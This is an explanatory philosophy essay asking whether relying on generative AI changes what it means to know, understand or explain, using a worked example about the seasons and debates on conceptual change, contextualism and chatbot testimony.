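# Does using generative AI change what it means to know, understand or explain something?

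## The question and the words it turns on

Generative AI refers to computer systems that produce new text, images or code on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous quantities of text. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information.

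Relying on generative AI raises questions for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related achievements such as understanding. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people can claim to know things on the basis of AI outputs and how AI might help them understand the world. He notes that the study of such questions is not yet an established field. Some philosophers go further and argue that relying on AI changes what it takes for a person to know, understand, explain or be competent. Others reply that people have relied on outside help for as long as they have had writing. This dispute is about the people who use AI. Whether AI systems themselves understand anything is a separate question, and either answer to it is compatible with either side of the dispute.

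### The seasons case

A friend asks Ana why winters are cold. Ana puts the question to a chatbot, gets back a page of clear, correct prose, and sends it on. The friend receives the same page in each of these four versions of the story:

- Version A: Ana forwards the page unread.
- Version B: She reads it, believes it and can repeat it.
- Version C: She works through it until she can answer new questions about the seasons unaided.
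- Version D: She answers new questions just as well as in C, but only with the chatbot at hand.

In Version D, Ana gives right answers with the chatbot but can't answer dependably without it. This covers a range of cases, from typing in each new question and reading out the reply to steering the chatbot with her own questions and putting the answer together from what comes back.

The explanation on the page is the standard one. Earth spins around an axis that leans about 23 degrees from upright, and the axis keeps pointing the same way as the planet travels round the Sun, so the North Pole leans toward the Sun around June and away from it around December. In the hemisphere that leans away, the Sun stays low in the sky, its light spreads over more ground, and the days are short. At 45 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Milan and Minneapolis, a square metre of flat ground gets more than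 twice as much sunlight at noon in late June as at noon in late December, and the June day is nearly seven hours longer. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* also describes the usual mistake of thinking that summer comes when Earth is closer to the Sun. The mistake is easy to make because things near a fire are warmer than things far from it.

Now suppose the friend asks three follow-up questions that the page doesn't cover. When is winter in Australia? What would happen to the seasons if the axis had no tilt? And how can Earth be nearest the Sun in January?

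Winter in Australia runs from June to August, because the tilt that turns the north toward the Sun in those months turns the south away from it. Astronomy Notes, an online textbook, points out that if distance from the Sun made the seasons, both hemispheres would have the same season at the same time. Plenty of people could get the date right from having seen pictures of Christmas on an Australian beach, so a correct answer shows little about Ana's understanding unless she can work it out from the tilt.

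If Earth's axis were not tilted, the seasons would almost disappear. The poles would still be colder than the equator, because sunlight would still reach them at a slant, but each place would get nearly the same sunlight all year. Tilt has a similar effect on other planets. Venus has a tilt of 177.3 degrees, according to the astronomy website EarthSky. That makes it upside down, but its axis is less than three degrees from upright, so it has hardly any seasons. Uranus lies almost on its side, at 97 degrees, and has extreme seasons.

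The January question is the hardest, and it reveals a particular confusion. A reader can take "tilted toward the Sun" to mean "closer to the Sun", and so keep the old mistake while using the new wording. The tilt brings northern ground only a few thousand kilometres nearer, and the orbit changes the distance far more. According to Astronomy Notes, Earth is 147.1 million kilometres from the Sun at its nearest, in January, and 152.1 million at its farthest. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the planet as a whole gets about 7 percent more of it in January than in July, but in the northern winter the tilt has a much larger effect.

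Suppose Ana has no chatbot open in A and B when the friend returns. In A she can draw only on what she believed before, which may well be the distance theory. In B she has the page's sentences, and she can truthfully reply "because of the tilt" to all three questions without answering any of them. She might work out one or two answers on the spot, which would move her toward C. In C she answers all three and can show how each answer follows from the tilt of the axis. In D the friend hears answers as good as those in C, so the three questions can distinguish C from D only once somebody takes the chatbot away.

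### The words

Knowledge-that is knowing that something is so. For example, Ana knew that winters are colder than summers before the friend asked. Philosophers usually say this kind of knowledge requires at least a true belief, plus something that keeps it from being true by luck, such as good reasons or a reliable source. In A, she has not formed any belief from the page. In B, she has a true belief that the tilt makes winters cold, and whether she knows it depends on whether taking a chatbot's word meets the second requirement.

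Understanding-why is grasping why something is so, well enough to use the reason in new cases. Ana can know that the tilt makes winters cold without understanding why they are cold, because "the tilt makes winters cold" is itself a fact she can memorise and repeat. That may be all she has in B. The follow-up questions test for understanding-why because they are new cases that the page didn't cover. If the page had answered them, Ana could have memorised those answers too, and the friend would have needed different questions.

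Philosophers use "testimony" to mean coming to believe something because someone said so, which is how most people learned nearly everything they know about history or distant countries. When the friend believes that the tilt causes winter because of the page Ana sent, the friend is relying on testimony. It is less clear whether Ana's own belief in B counts as testimony, because she believes the page on the grounds that it came from the chatbot, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is a "someone" in the relevant sense.

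The word "explanation" can mean a product or an act, and the seasons case separates the two. The product is the text or content that answers a why-question, and the friend gets the same good answer in all four versions. The act is a person giving that answer to someone and taking responsibility for it, which involves being ready to defend it, correct it and take the blame if it turns out wrong. In version A, the friend has received an explanation, but it is not clear that anyone has performed the act of explaining.

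Competence is a person's reliable ability to succeed at a kind of task under stated conditions. One lucky answer about Australia is not enough, because the ability must be reliable. A pilot may be competent to land in clear weather but not in fog. Ana in C is competent at answering questions about the seasons, alone or in company. Ana in D is competent at the same task, provided the chatbot is available. When people call someone competent without naming any conditions, the listener has to guess which ones they have in mind.

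### How a chatbot composes an answer

An LLM writes its answer about the seasons one fragment of text at a time, each usually a word or part of a word. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings in the model so that it better predicts the next fragment across a vast collection of documents. Further training then favours replies that are helpful and correct. When Ana types her question, the model computes the probability that each fragment in its vocabulary comes next. It selects one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process hundreds of times until the reply is complete. After the words "winters are cold because the Earth's axis is", most of the probability will fall on "tilted" and its near equivalents. The model does not check the sentence against the Earth and the Sun in that step; the answer comes out right because training has made the right words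 probable. A search engine instead looks through an index of existing pages, each with an address and usually an author or publisher whom Ana could check, and lists the ones that fit. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* draws a similar contrast between earlier digital tools, which mainly retrieved and processed information, and AI that generates text and explains. The reply Ana gets did not exist until she asked for it, and the same question tomorrow would probably bring different wording. In practice the two kinds of tool now overlap. Many chatbots run a web search first and compose the reply from the text of the pages they find, while search engines place AI-written summaries above their results, and Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read those summaries. The wording of such a reply is still new, and it may or may not match the pages behind it.

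### The two opposed claims

One claim is that relying on AI changes the standards for a word like "understands", meaning how much a person must have or do before the word applies. It starts from the fact that people ordinarily judge understanding by what a person produces. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks what happens to a culture when a student's essay or an analyst's report no longer implies that its author understood the subject. The term "intellectual debt" comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who used it in 2019 for the habit of relying on things that work before anyone can explain them, as doctors and patients did with aspirin for most of a century. O'Sullivan argues that institutions used to take on such debt deliberately and for narrow purposes, and that generative AI has made it a routine part of knowledge work. He adds that composing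 a text is one way people get to know their subject, so a person who hands over the composing may also miss a chance to learn. In HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, 94 percent reported using generative AI to help with assessed work, and having it explain concepts, as Ana does, was among the most common uses.

O'Sullivan writes about what a culture stands to lose and does not propose new definitions, but someone who shares his starting point could argue for them. If people will nearly always have a chatbot to hand, perhaps "understands" should loosen to include Ana in D. Or perhaps it should tighten, so that a well-written page counts for very little and only the unaided answers in C are enough. Either way, the requirement for understanding would change.

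The rival claim is that relying on AI continues an old pattern. Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, has defended AI-assisted writing by arguing that "writers have always relied on external supports", including teachers, editors, dictionaries and style guides. He is quoted in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a blog post that takes the other side. His magazine also published *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), an essay credited to the model ChatGPT 5.4, which describes AI as "unusual in its power and speed, but not in principle". It argues that the solitary author who makes every sentence from nothing never existed, so getting more help does not change what kind of thing writing is. It also holds that readers should judge a piece by whether it is true, useful or illuminating, and that how the writer came by the sentences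 is a separate and less important question. The philosopher Andy Clark makes a broader claim in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), that building thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources is part of human nature.

On this second view, every version of Ana is familiar, and the existing words can already describe her. Long before chatbots, people passed on leaflets they had not read and pupils recited textbooks they had not understood. Some students learned the material until they no longer needed the book, while others did well as long as they had it open in front of them.

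A reader can accept that people have long relied on outside help and remain undecided about whether generative AI changes what the words mean. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper about advanced students, grants that notebooks and calculators have long taken part in remembering and calculating, but still treats generative AI as something that can change how a person performs a task and how the contributions to it are divided. Both sides can also agree on what Ana can and cannot do in A to D. They disagree about whether the word "understands" applies to Ana in D, and whether the answer would have been the same before chatbots existed.

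## What it would take for a technology to change what a word means

"AI changes what it means to understand" could be a claim about at least five different things: the concept (what the word "understands" applies to), people's conception of understanding (what they believe about the thing the word applies to), the standard (how much a person needs before the word applies), the test (the evidence people use to decide whether it applies), or the value people place on understanding. All five have changed for other words without AI.

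Astronomers changed the concept of a planet in 2006. Better telescopes had revealed many small icy bodies beyond Neptune, and one of them, Eris, at first appeared bigger than Pluto. Astronomers had to either accept a very long list of planets or redefine the word. The International Astronomical Union voted to require that a planet have cleared other bodies from around its orbit. Pluto hasn't, so it stopped counting as a planet, although nothing about Pluto had changed.

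Stomach ulcers are a case where only the conception changed. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed them on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. Doctors had to change their beliefs and treatments, but "ulcer" still referred to the same sores.

High blood pressure is an example of a changed standard. In 2017 two American heart associations lowered the threshold for it from 140/90 to 130/80, so millions of Americans now had the condition although their blood pressure hadn't changed. Paternity is an example of a changed test. Courts once relied on marriage records, testimony and blood groups, which could rule a man out but could seldom show that he was the father. They now use DNA to answer the same question. Handwriting is an example of a changed value. Neat handwriting could get a clerk a job in 1870, before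 typewriters took over most of that work. People still agree about whose handwriting is good, but employers no longer pay for it.

The concept and the standard are the hardest pair to tell apart, because changing either one changes which things the word covers. The doctors kept the same measurement of blood pressure and changed the cutoff for "high," which had always been open to choice. The astronomers added a new kind of requirement, since nothing in the old use of "planet" had to do with clearing an orbit. This difference is a usable guide, though it won't settle every case.

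### The ventilator and the definition of death

Philosophers who study how technology affects concepts nearly always start with the mechanical ventilator. Hillenbrink and Löhr's *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* lists it alongside autonomous weapons and gene editing as a technology that challenges an existing concept, which for the ventilator is death. Before ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped a few minutes later. The signs of death came together, so nobody had to decide which mattered most.

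By the 1960s doctors could keep air moving through the lungs of patients who had no detectable brain activity, and their hearts went on beating. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes these patients as "dead" judging by their breathing and brain activity but "alive" judging by their hearts. Hospitals had to decide which they were, because surgeons wanted to know whether they could take organs for transplant and families wanted to know whether switching off the machine would be killing. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that a permanently non-functioning brain should count as death, and many countries later wrote some version of this into law.

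It's harder than it looks to tell which of the five things changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* separates the definition of death from the bodily standard for it and from the clinical tests. Death might be defined as the organism irreversibly ceasing to function as an integrated whole, or as the irreversible loss of the person. The standard is the bodily condition that meets the definition, such as the end of circulation and breathing, or the end of all brain function. The tests are what doctors do at the bedside, such as taking the patient off the ventilator for a few minutes to see whether rising carbon dioxide triggers a breath. These layers match concept, standard and test fairly well, except that a "standard" here sets which condition counts, as well as how much is required.

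On one reading, death has always meant the end of the organism as a working whole, and doctors concluded that the brain was a better guide to this than the heart. On another, people who call a warm patient with a beating heart dead, because the person is gone for good, have adopted a new concept. Critics of brain death argue that a body on a ventilator is still a living organism, and also that no bedside test can establish that every brain function has stopped for good. A person could accept either objection and reject the other. So the best-known example of a technology changing a concept may not be one, and philosophers still disagree about it after more than fifty years.

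### Löhr's argument about inferences

Guido Löhr, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2023 that philosophers can leave that dispute open. Deciding whether the concept of death changed, or whether doctors only began to apply the old one differently, would require a theory of what makes a concept the same over time, and philosophers don't agree on one. But people link concepts by inference. From "he is dead" they infer that his wife is a widow, that his heirs can inherit and that doctors may stop treating him. From "he is warm and breathing" they infer that he isn't dead. The ventilator made that last inference unreliable, and people then grew unsure about the others. The trouble on the wards would have been the same whether or not the concept of death had changed. Löhr concludes that social life is disrupted by changes in the inferences between linked concepts, which can happen whether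 or not any single concept changes.

Before chatbots, a friend who got a clear page about the seasons from Ana would have inferred that she understood them, and therefore that she could answer follow-up questions and deserved some credit for the page. Chatbots weaken the inference from the page to her understanding, which is O'Sullivan's worry. On Löhr's account, this is already a disruption.

A change in what counts as good evidence that someone understands doesn't by itself change what "understands" means. If a city starts washing its streets at night, wet pavement stops being good evidence of rain, but "rain" still means what it always did. Löhr can ignore the difference between evidence and meaning because he wants to explain where the disruption comes from, but someone who claims that AI changes what it *means* to understand has to address it.

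A rough way to tell the two kinds of inference apart is to imagine someone who rejects one of them. If a woman sincerely denies that dogs are animals, you start to wonder whether she means what you mean by "dog". If she denies that dogs make good pets, you assume she means the same thing by the word and has a different opinion of dogs. Similarly, a teacher who denies that a good essay shows understanding is giving an opinion about essays, and a common one these days. But if a teacher says that a pupil fully understands why winters are cold but couldn't begin to say when winter falls in Australia, it's harder to tell what the teacher means by "understands". The inference that chatbots have damaged, from fluent prose to understanding, looks like the one about pets, which people can reject without changing what the word means.

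### Gaps, conflicts and misalignments

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, 2023) defines a conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it, and sorts these challenges into gaps, overlaps and misalignments.

A gap occurs when people lack a word for something new. If doctors could grow a foetus in an artificial womb, they would need a name for taking it out after forty weeks. "Giving birth" seems wrong, because a birth involves two living beings and this would involve only one.

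In an overlap, more than one existing word fits and nobody can say which fits better, as when the ventilator patients seemed both dead and alive. Some philosophers prefer to call this a conflict, because two words can both fit without causing confusion, as "brown" and "dog" do for a brown dog. Confusion arises when the words exclude each other.

Misalignment is harder to notice because people can keep using the word without difficulty. Hopster's example is online political debate, where citizens and non-citizens can take part on equal terms and help to set the agenda. The people who make up the "public sphere" are therefore no longer the same as the people who can vote. On reflection, people may not like the consequences of still using the old word. Even then, the concept may survive. Hopster suggests that "democratic public sphere" is worth keeping and that people are arguing over rival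 conceptions of it. He takes "conception" from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant a particular interpretation of a shared concept, which goes a little beyond people's beliefs about a thing.

Philosophers have classed the ventilator case both as a gap and as an overlap, and each label fits at a different time. At first it was an overlap, because the patients met one criterion for being dead and another for being alive. Once doctors had settled on the brain as the criterion, they had no name for a dead patient whose heart was beating, and "brain death" filled that gap.

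Ana in version D, who answers well but only with the chatbot at hand, could be a case of any of the three. It's a conflict if "she understands" and "she doesn't understand" both seem right. It's a gap if English needs a new word for dependable success with a chatbot. It's a misalignment if everyone readily says she understands, then regrets it when the chatbot goes down during an exam. Hopster also describes "silent" changes, in which a word moves into a new area without puzzling anyone, as privacy did with "genetic privacy". So a lack of public argument about "understands" would be weak evidence that its meaning hasn't changed.

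People who decide to change a word may be repairing it or adapting it. Repair is for words that were already defective. Some feminist philosophers argue that "misogyny", taken to mean a hatred of all women, was never much use, because it applied to almost none of the men who mistreated particular women. Adaptation is for words that worked until circumstances changed. There was nothing much wrong with "dead" in 1940, and the new term "brain death" helped keep it useful. To justify repairing "understands", someone has to show that the word was defective before chatbots existed, perhaps because people have always applied it too readily to fluent talkers. To justify adapting it, they have to say what purpose the word used to serve and show that it no longer serves it. This is where arguments about the purpose of words like "knows" are relevant. Hopster adds that people can respond to pressure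 on a concept by preserving it as it is.

### The bank case

People can also become stricter in applying a word without changing its meaning. In the standard example, from the philosopher Keith DeRose, Keith and his wife are driving home on a Friday afternoon and want to pay in their salary cheques, but the queue at the bank is long. It doesn't matter much when they pay the cheques in, and Keith says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

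In the second version, they have just written a large cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Keith has the same evidence and is as confident as before that the bank will be open, but now he says he doesn't know, and he goes in to check.

Contextualists hold that Keith speaks truly both times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) explains, they think a sentence of the form "she knows that so-and-so" makes a complete claim only relative to a standard, which the speaker's situation sets. The usual comparison is with "tall", since a coach can call a boy tall among his classmates and short among professional basketball players without redefining the word. Contextualism is therefore a thesis about the word "knows", not about knowledge itself. An earlier version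 of that entry cites Hector-Neri Castañeda's observation that what counts as knowing the date Columbus reached America may differ between a television quiz, a school essay and a dispute with a famous historian.

A curious friend might say that Ana in D understands the seasons, while an examiner deciding whether to license her as a science teacher might say that she doesn't. They could both be right, even though they are using the same word about the same person. Chatbots could also raise the standard for everyone at once by reminding people of a way they might be wrong, much as Keith's wife does when she mentions changed hours. So if teachers become stricter or more relaxed about who "really understands", that alone doesn't prove there is a new concept.

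Contextualism is controversial. Its own defenders admit that people have to be argued into it, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists several rival explanations of cases like Keith's. One is that the stakes for Keith himself decide whether he knows, whoever is talking about him. Another is that he knows in both versions, but saying so in the second would wrongly suggest that there's no need to check. Others are psychological, for example that a vivid possibility of error distorts people's judgement. *Against Contextualism* (2013) discusses Kent Bach and Jennifer Nagel's doubt about whether Keith could stay as confident when so much depends on the bank. If his confidence drops, he may no longer know simply because he no longer firmly believes. The paper accepts DeRose's first reply to Bach and Nagel as reasonable, then tries to extend their objection.

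Schaffer and Knobe (2012) review experiments that challenge the assumption that ordinary speakers' use of "know" shifts with context in the way philosophers expected. Their own experiments support a different kind of context-dependence, in which knowing something always means knowing it *rather than* some alternative. On this view, Keith might know that the bank opens on Saturdays rather than only on weekdays, without knowing that it has kept its Saturday hours rather than dropped them last week.

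The warning about Ana holds whichever of these accounts is right, because on all of them "knows" keeps the same meaning from one conversation to the next. They differ on whether what changes is the standard, Keith's situation, what it would be helpful to say, or his state of mind. Any of these could also change for people who use AI. The experiments suggest that philosophers shouldn't guess how ordinary people use these words, and this applies to "understands" as much as to "knows".

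### Travelling concepts and new ones

The idea of a shifting standard fits "understands" better than "knows", because understanding comes in degrees. People can understand something slightly, fairly well or completely, but we don't say that someone knows *very much* that the bank is open. Stokhof (2025) points out in *On Travelling Concepts* that "understands" also needs a comparison class, as when we say that someone understands something well for a four-year-old.

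He goes further than the contextualists. He thinks that understanding is a "travelling concept", which takes on somewhat different features in each practice that uses it but stays recognisably the same. To understand is to be able to do something in the right way, and the right way depends on who is doing it and what for. People use different criteria to judge whether a school pupil, a civil engineer and a mathematics professor understand calculus, and none of the three versions of the concept is more genuine than the others. These differences exist at the same time, so they aren't successive stages in the concept's history.

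Stokhof keeps one distinction from the older debate, between changing a concept and changing what we know about the thing it applies to. New technology often changes only what we know. When a concept does change, he thinks the cause is the role people give the technology in their daily lives. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but most people's lives didn't change, because most people don't play chess. Chatbots, by contrast, answer questions and write essays, which nearly everyone has to do at some point.

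Stokhof mostly discusses whether the word applies to AI systems, but one part of his argument concerns their users. Schools often test understanding with words alone, and he argues that this works because the words stand in for other abilities. A pupil who can pick Pythagoras's theorem from a list but can't use it in a calculation doesn't understand it. Ana in B, who can only repeat the page, is in much the same position. Stokhof argues that people's verbal skill is always tied to action within a shared practice, so saying that a chatbot "understands language" would fork the concept, leaving one word for two different things.

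The weak point of this view is that if a concept can take on new features in each new setting, it's hard to see what would make it a different concept. Stokhof's answer is that a practice has to have a point for the people in it, and that human bodies and the physical world limit which practices are possible. Within those limits, he thinks it is up to people to decide what counts as a different concept. That position is reasonable, but it means that someone who says "AI has changed what understanding is" may be proposing a change as much as reporting one.

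The philosopher L. A. Paul avoids the fork in another way, by designing a separate concept for what LLMs have, so that "understanding" doesn't have to be stretched to fit machines or tightened to exclude them. Astronomers did something similar when they began to call planets around other stars "exoplanets". The new concept doesn't settle what to say about Ana in D, who is a person using a machine. Someone could coin a word for her situation too, but schools and employers would still have to decide whether it counts for as much as understanding does.

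### What would count as evidence

Verdicts about AI users can't settle much unless the people giving them know what the user can do with the tool and without it. Otherwise they may only be disagreeing about the facts. It also helps to ask for a verdict on a similar case from before AI, such as a pupil in 1985 who answers well as long as the textbook is open. If people say the same about that pupil as about Ana in D, then generative AI hasn't changed the verdict. With those two precautions, each kind of change would leave its own evidence:

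- The concept has changed if people who agree on everything Ana can do now apply "understands" by a different rule. They might drop the requirement to cope with new cases, or add one that has nothing to do with how much she can do, such as having written the words herself. The new rule should show up in cases without AI as well.
- The conception has changed if people give the same verdicts on A to D as before, but hold different beliefs about what understanding is or how a person gets it. Surveys could pick this up, as long as they ask about particular cases too.
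- The standard has changed if the same abilities matter as before and people want more or less of them, say five new questions answered where two used to be enough. If the cause is higher stakes or fresh suspicion, verdicts should relax again in a setting where little depends on the answer.
- The test has changed if people have stopped trusting some kind of evidence but agree with the old verdicts once they know the facts. A teacher who no longer accepts take-home essays, but would accept one that she had watched a pupil write, has changed only her test.
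- The value has changed if people still agree on who understands but spend less time teaching it, pay less for it or stop admiring it, as happened with neat handwriting and may have happened with mental arithmetic after calculators. Hiring and school timetables are better evidence here than opinions about the word.

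## Knowing something because a chatbot said so

Ana in version B has a true belief, taken from the chatbot's page, that the tilt of Earth's axis makes winters cold. Whether she knows it depends on what keeps it from being a lucky guess. She hasn't measured the height of the Sun or worked anything out from the geometry, so she has only the chatbot's reply. That could be enough for her to know it in at least three ways.

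She could be taking a speaker's word for it. On most accounts, a child who learns about the tilt from a teacher knows about it, even if she couldn't defend it in an argument. The usual conditions are that the teacher knows the subject and is sincere, and that the child has no good reason to doubt her. Philosophers disagree about whether the child also needs her own evidence that teachers are usually right. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot can't meet the conditions the teacher has to meet, because knowledge and sincerity both require beliefs and chatbots don't have beliefs in the usual sense.

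Ana's case could instead be like reading an instrument. Someone who reads 4 degrees off a thermometer knows the temperature without knowing any physics, as long as the thermometer works and the temperature is within its range. Many philosophers add that the person needs some reason to believe these conditions hold, which most people get from years of using thermometers. A chatbot's reply about the seasons depends on what people have written about them, and they mostly wrote what they did because of how the seasons work, so the reply has some connection to the facts. But it also depends on how Ana words her question and what she typed before it, and a chatbot has no printed range, as a thermometer does, showing which questions it answers reliably.

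Or she could be relying on a track record, meaning that the source has been right many times on questions like this one. She wouldn't need to know why it was right. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI model that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data show that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, and he thinks it's fair to say that people are justified in believing the next one. But AlphaFold 2 always does the same kind of task, while Ana's chatbot will answer questions about anything, so she has to decide which of its past answers were to questions "like this one".

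### Whether a chatbot can testify

The best-developed argument against the speaker route comes from Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, who build on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. It goes roughly like this:

1. To testify is to assert something.
2. Asserting something is an action, in which the speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim and accept what follows from it.
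3. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
4. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
5. So a machine can't testify.

Hardly anyone disputes the link between testifying and asserting, but people often require more of testimony than assertion. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a woman, Bertha, with a brain injury. When Bertha sees a deer she believes it's a horse, yet she reliably reports a deer. Her neighbour can learn from her that there's a deer on the trail. If that's right, a speaker doesn't have to believe what she says for others to learn from her, and Magnus's point about beliefs isn't decisive. But Bertha is still a person making an assertion, and her neighbour can complain to her if she gets it wrong.

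Cases like one of Brandom's make it attractive to think that assertion involves commitment. A two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but she doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, so she doesn't really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about ChatGPT, which can report that red things aren't green but can't stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so that contrast won't hold for every machine. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) instead treats assertion as the exercise of an ability to pass on knowledge in a certain way. On this account, systems without that ability don't assert anything, but they may still pass on knowledge in a different way.

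Small children are a problem for the claim that only responsible beings can make assertions. If a four-year-old says that Grandma is at the door, most people would say she told them so, though nobody would hold her to account as they would an adult. A defender can reply that adults do correct her, and that she is learning to answer for what she says. But people correct chatbots too. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of data to argue that people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. They argue with chatbots, get annoyed when the answers are evasive and cite them in discussions, and companies design chatbots to apologise and take things back. The paper's evidence for this view is partly introspective. People also get angry at printers, so how users treat a machine doesn't settle whether it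 can answer for what it says.

Sparrow and Flenady think nobody can hold a machine responsible because it makes no sense to say that a machine feels remorse or suffers punishment. They say their argument also works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents. One could reply that the company is the speaker. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, after the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was answerable for the chatbot much as it would be for a printed timetable. Treating the company as the speaker works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose makers don't stand behind each answer. Google puts a disclaimer about possible mistakes under its AI search answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews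 are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

Another candidate is the people who wrote the training text. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, accepts that letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages are testimony because they originate with human beings, but calls the output of Siri or ChatGPT "fake testimony". *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes language models as inheriting the products of people's testimony without inheriting those people's standing as testifiers. That inheritance supports a belief only if the corrections people made to one another survive the training, and the paper predicts that broad patterns will survive better than details of who said something or what counts against it. On that view, the claim that Earth's tilt causes the seasons is about as safe as anything a chatbot can pass on, because millions of people have repeated it and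 teachers have spent decades correcting mistakes about it.

The argument succeeds, I think most readers will find, against the idea that a chatbot testifies in the full sense that a teacher does.

 It doesn't show that Ana has learned nothing.

### Why a thermometer may be enough

Sparrow and Flenady go further, saying that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine. This is the weakest part of the case, and one of Brandom's own examples counts against it. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no judgement, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer that there's something red in front of it, because the squawks and the red things reliably go together. She can then reason from that conclusion as she would from any other belief.

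Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone can watch a machine for a while, conclude that it tracks the facts and form beliefs on that basis, but they insist that the responsibility is then hers. If Ana's friend challenges her, "the chatbot said so" is an excuse, and she still has to give a reason for relying on it. They think people overlook this because somebody has usually vouched for a machine long before anyone uses it, as a manufacturer does for a thermometer.

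That seems right about who is to blame for a mistake, but whether Ana knows something is a separate question. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) takes the reliabilist view that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, provided it tracks the truth reliably. The chatbot also doesn't have to be part of Ana's extended mind for her to know something from it, since a thermometer gives people knowledge without being part of anyone's mind.

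So we can learn from an instrument without a speaker, but only if the instrument is reliable. Magnus doubts that a chatbot has a definite level of reliability, the way a thermometer does. Its accuracy varies with the topic and the prompt, and engineers may change the model between conversations. He shows that the natural test, asking about things you already know, can mislead you. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about "inductive risk", a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and got a pretty good answer. He then asked about a related but obscure idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. The answer listed Karl Popper as one of the three people the thesis is named after.

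### An example with numbers

Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time on common topics and 60 percent of the time on obscure ones, and sounds equally confident on both. Ana tests it on 20 questions from subjects she knows well, which are mostly common topics, and it gets 19 right. She concludes that it's right 95 percent of the time.

If a fifth of her later questions are obscure, then for every 100 questions she asks, she'll get 4 wrong answers to the 80 common ones and 8 wrong answers to the 20 obscure ones. Overall accuracy will be 88 percent, and two thirds of the errors will come from the obscure questions. Her test figure was right for the questions she tested, but her later questions are a different mix.

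Now she asks about the seasons, a common topic, and gets the right answer. Does she know it if she can't tell which kind of topic it is? The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar puzzle famous. Henry is driving through a district full of fake barns, flat fronts that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." He's right and his eyesight is fine, but many philosophers say he doesn't know it's a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Others think he does.

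Ana resembles Henry in that she would have believed a wrong answer just as readily. Her claim to knowledge is weak if the test is whether her method could easily have misled her about something, because she could easily have asked an obscure question. It is much stronger if the test is whether she could easily have been wrong about the seasons, since the chatbot would very probably have given the same answer however she asked. The second test seems better, because under the first, a single unreliable chapter in a textbook would stop a pupil from knowing anything in the other chapters. Real users are also less helpless than Ana, since most people can guess that a chatbot will do better on the seasons than on the minor officials of a medieval town.

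Checking the cited source is like getting out of the car and walking round the barn. Suppose the page that the chatbot links to backs up a right answer 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent of the time. The chance that the answer is right then changes as follows:

| Topic | Before checking | The page backs the answer | The page doesn't back it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 99% | 68% |
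| Obscure | 60% | 93% | 14% |

Checking the linked page helps most on obscure topics, and Ana no longer has to know whether her topic is one of them. It also gives her belief a new basis. If an astronomer wrote the page, Ana is now relying on ordinary testimony, and the chatbot has helped her find it, as a librarian would. Seeing a link without opening it doesn't help her if wrong answers come with links too. The page also has to be independent, because if the chatbot took its mistake from that page, the page will contain the same mistake. (A machine-checked proof in mathematics avoids this problem, because a separate program verifies every step.) Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 percent of recent US news articles were partly or wholly written by AI, so a reader who checks a chatbot's answer may land on a page that another chatbot wrote.

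### Reliable answers and good reasons

Better chatbots would improve all these numbers, but *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that relying on their answers alone still wouldn't give someone knowledge. Hila uses the word "knowledge" only for beliefs whose holder has access to good reasons for them. LLMs offer only a reliable process for forming beliefs, because they pass on information whose reasons other people worked out earlier.

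Hila's conditions for reflective knowledge are less severe than that sounds. People must understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where they don't, consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are. They also have a duty to do this in their own fields. Ana could meet the condition about sources by finding out what chatbots are good at, but a doctor who copies a dose from one without thinking would not meet it. Taken literally, the stricter wording implies that a ten-year-old who has only heard from a teacher that the Sun is a star doesn't know it, and that was as true in 1985 as it is now.

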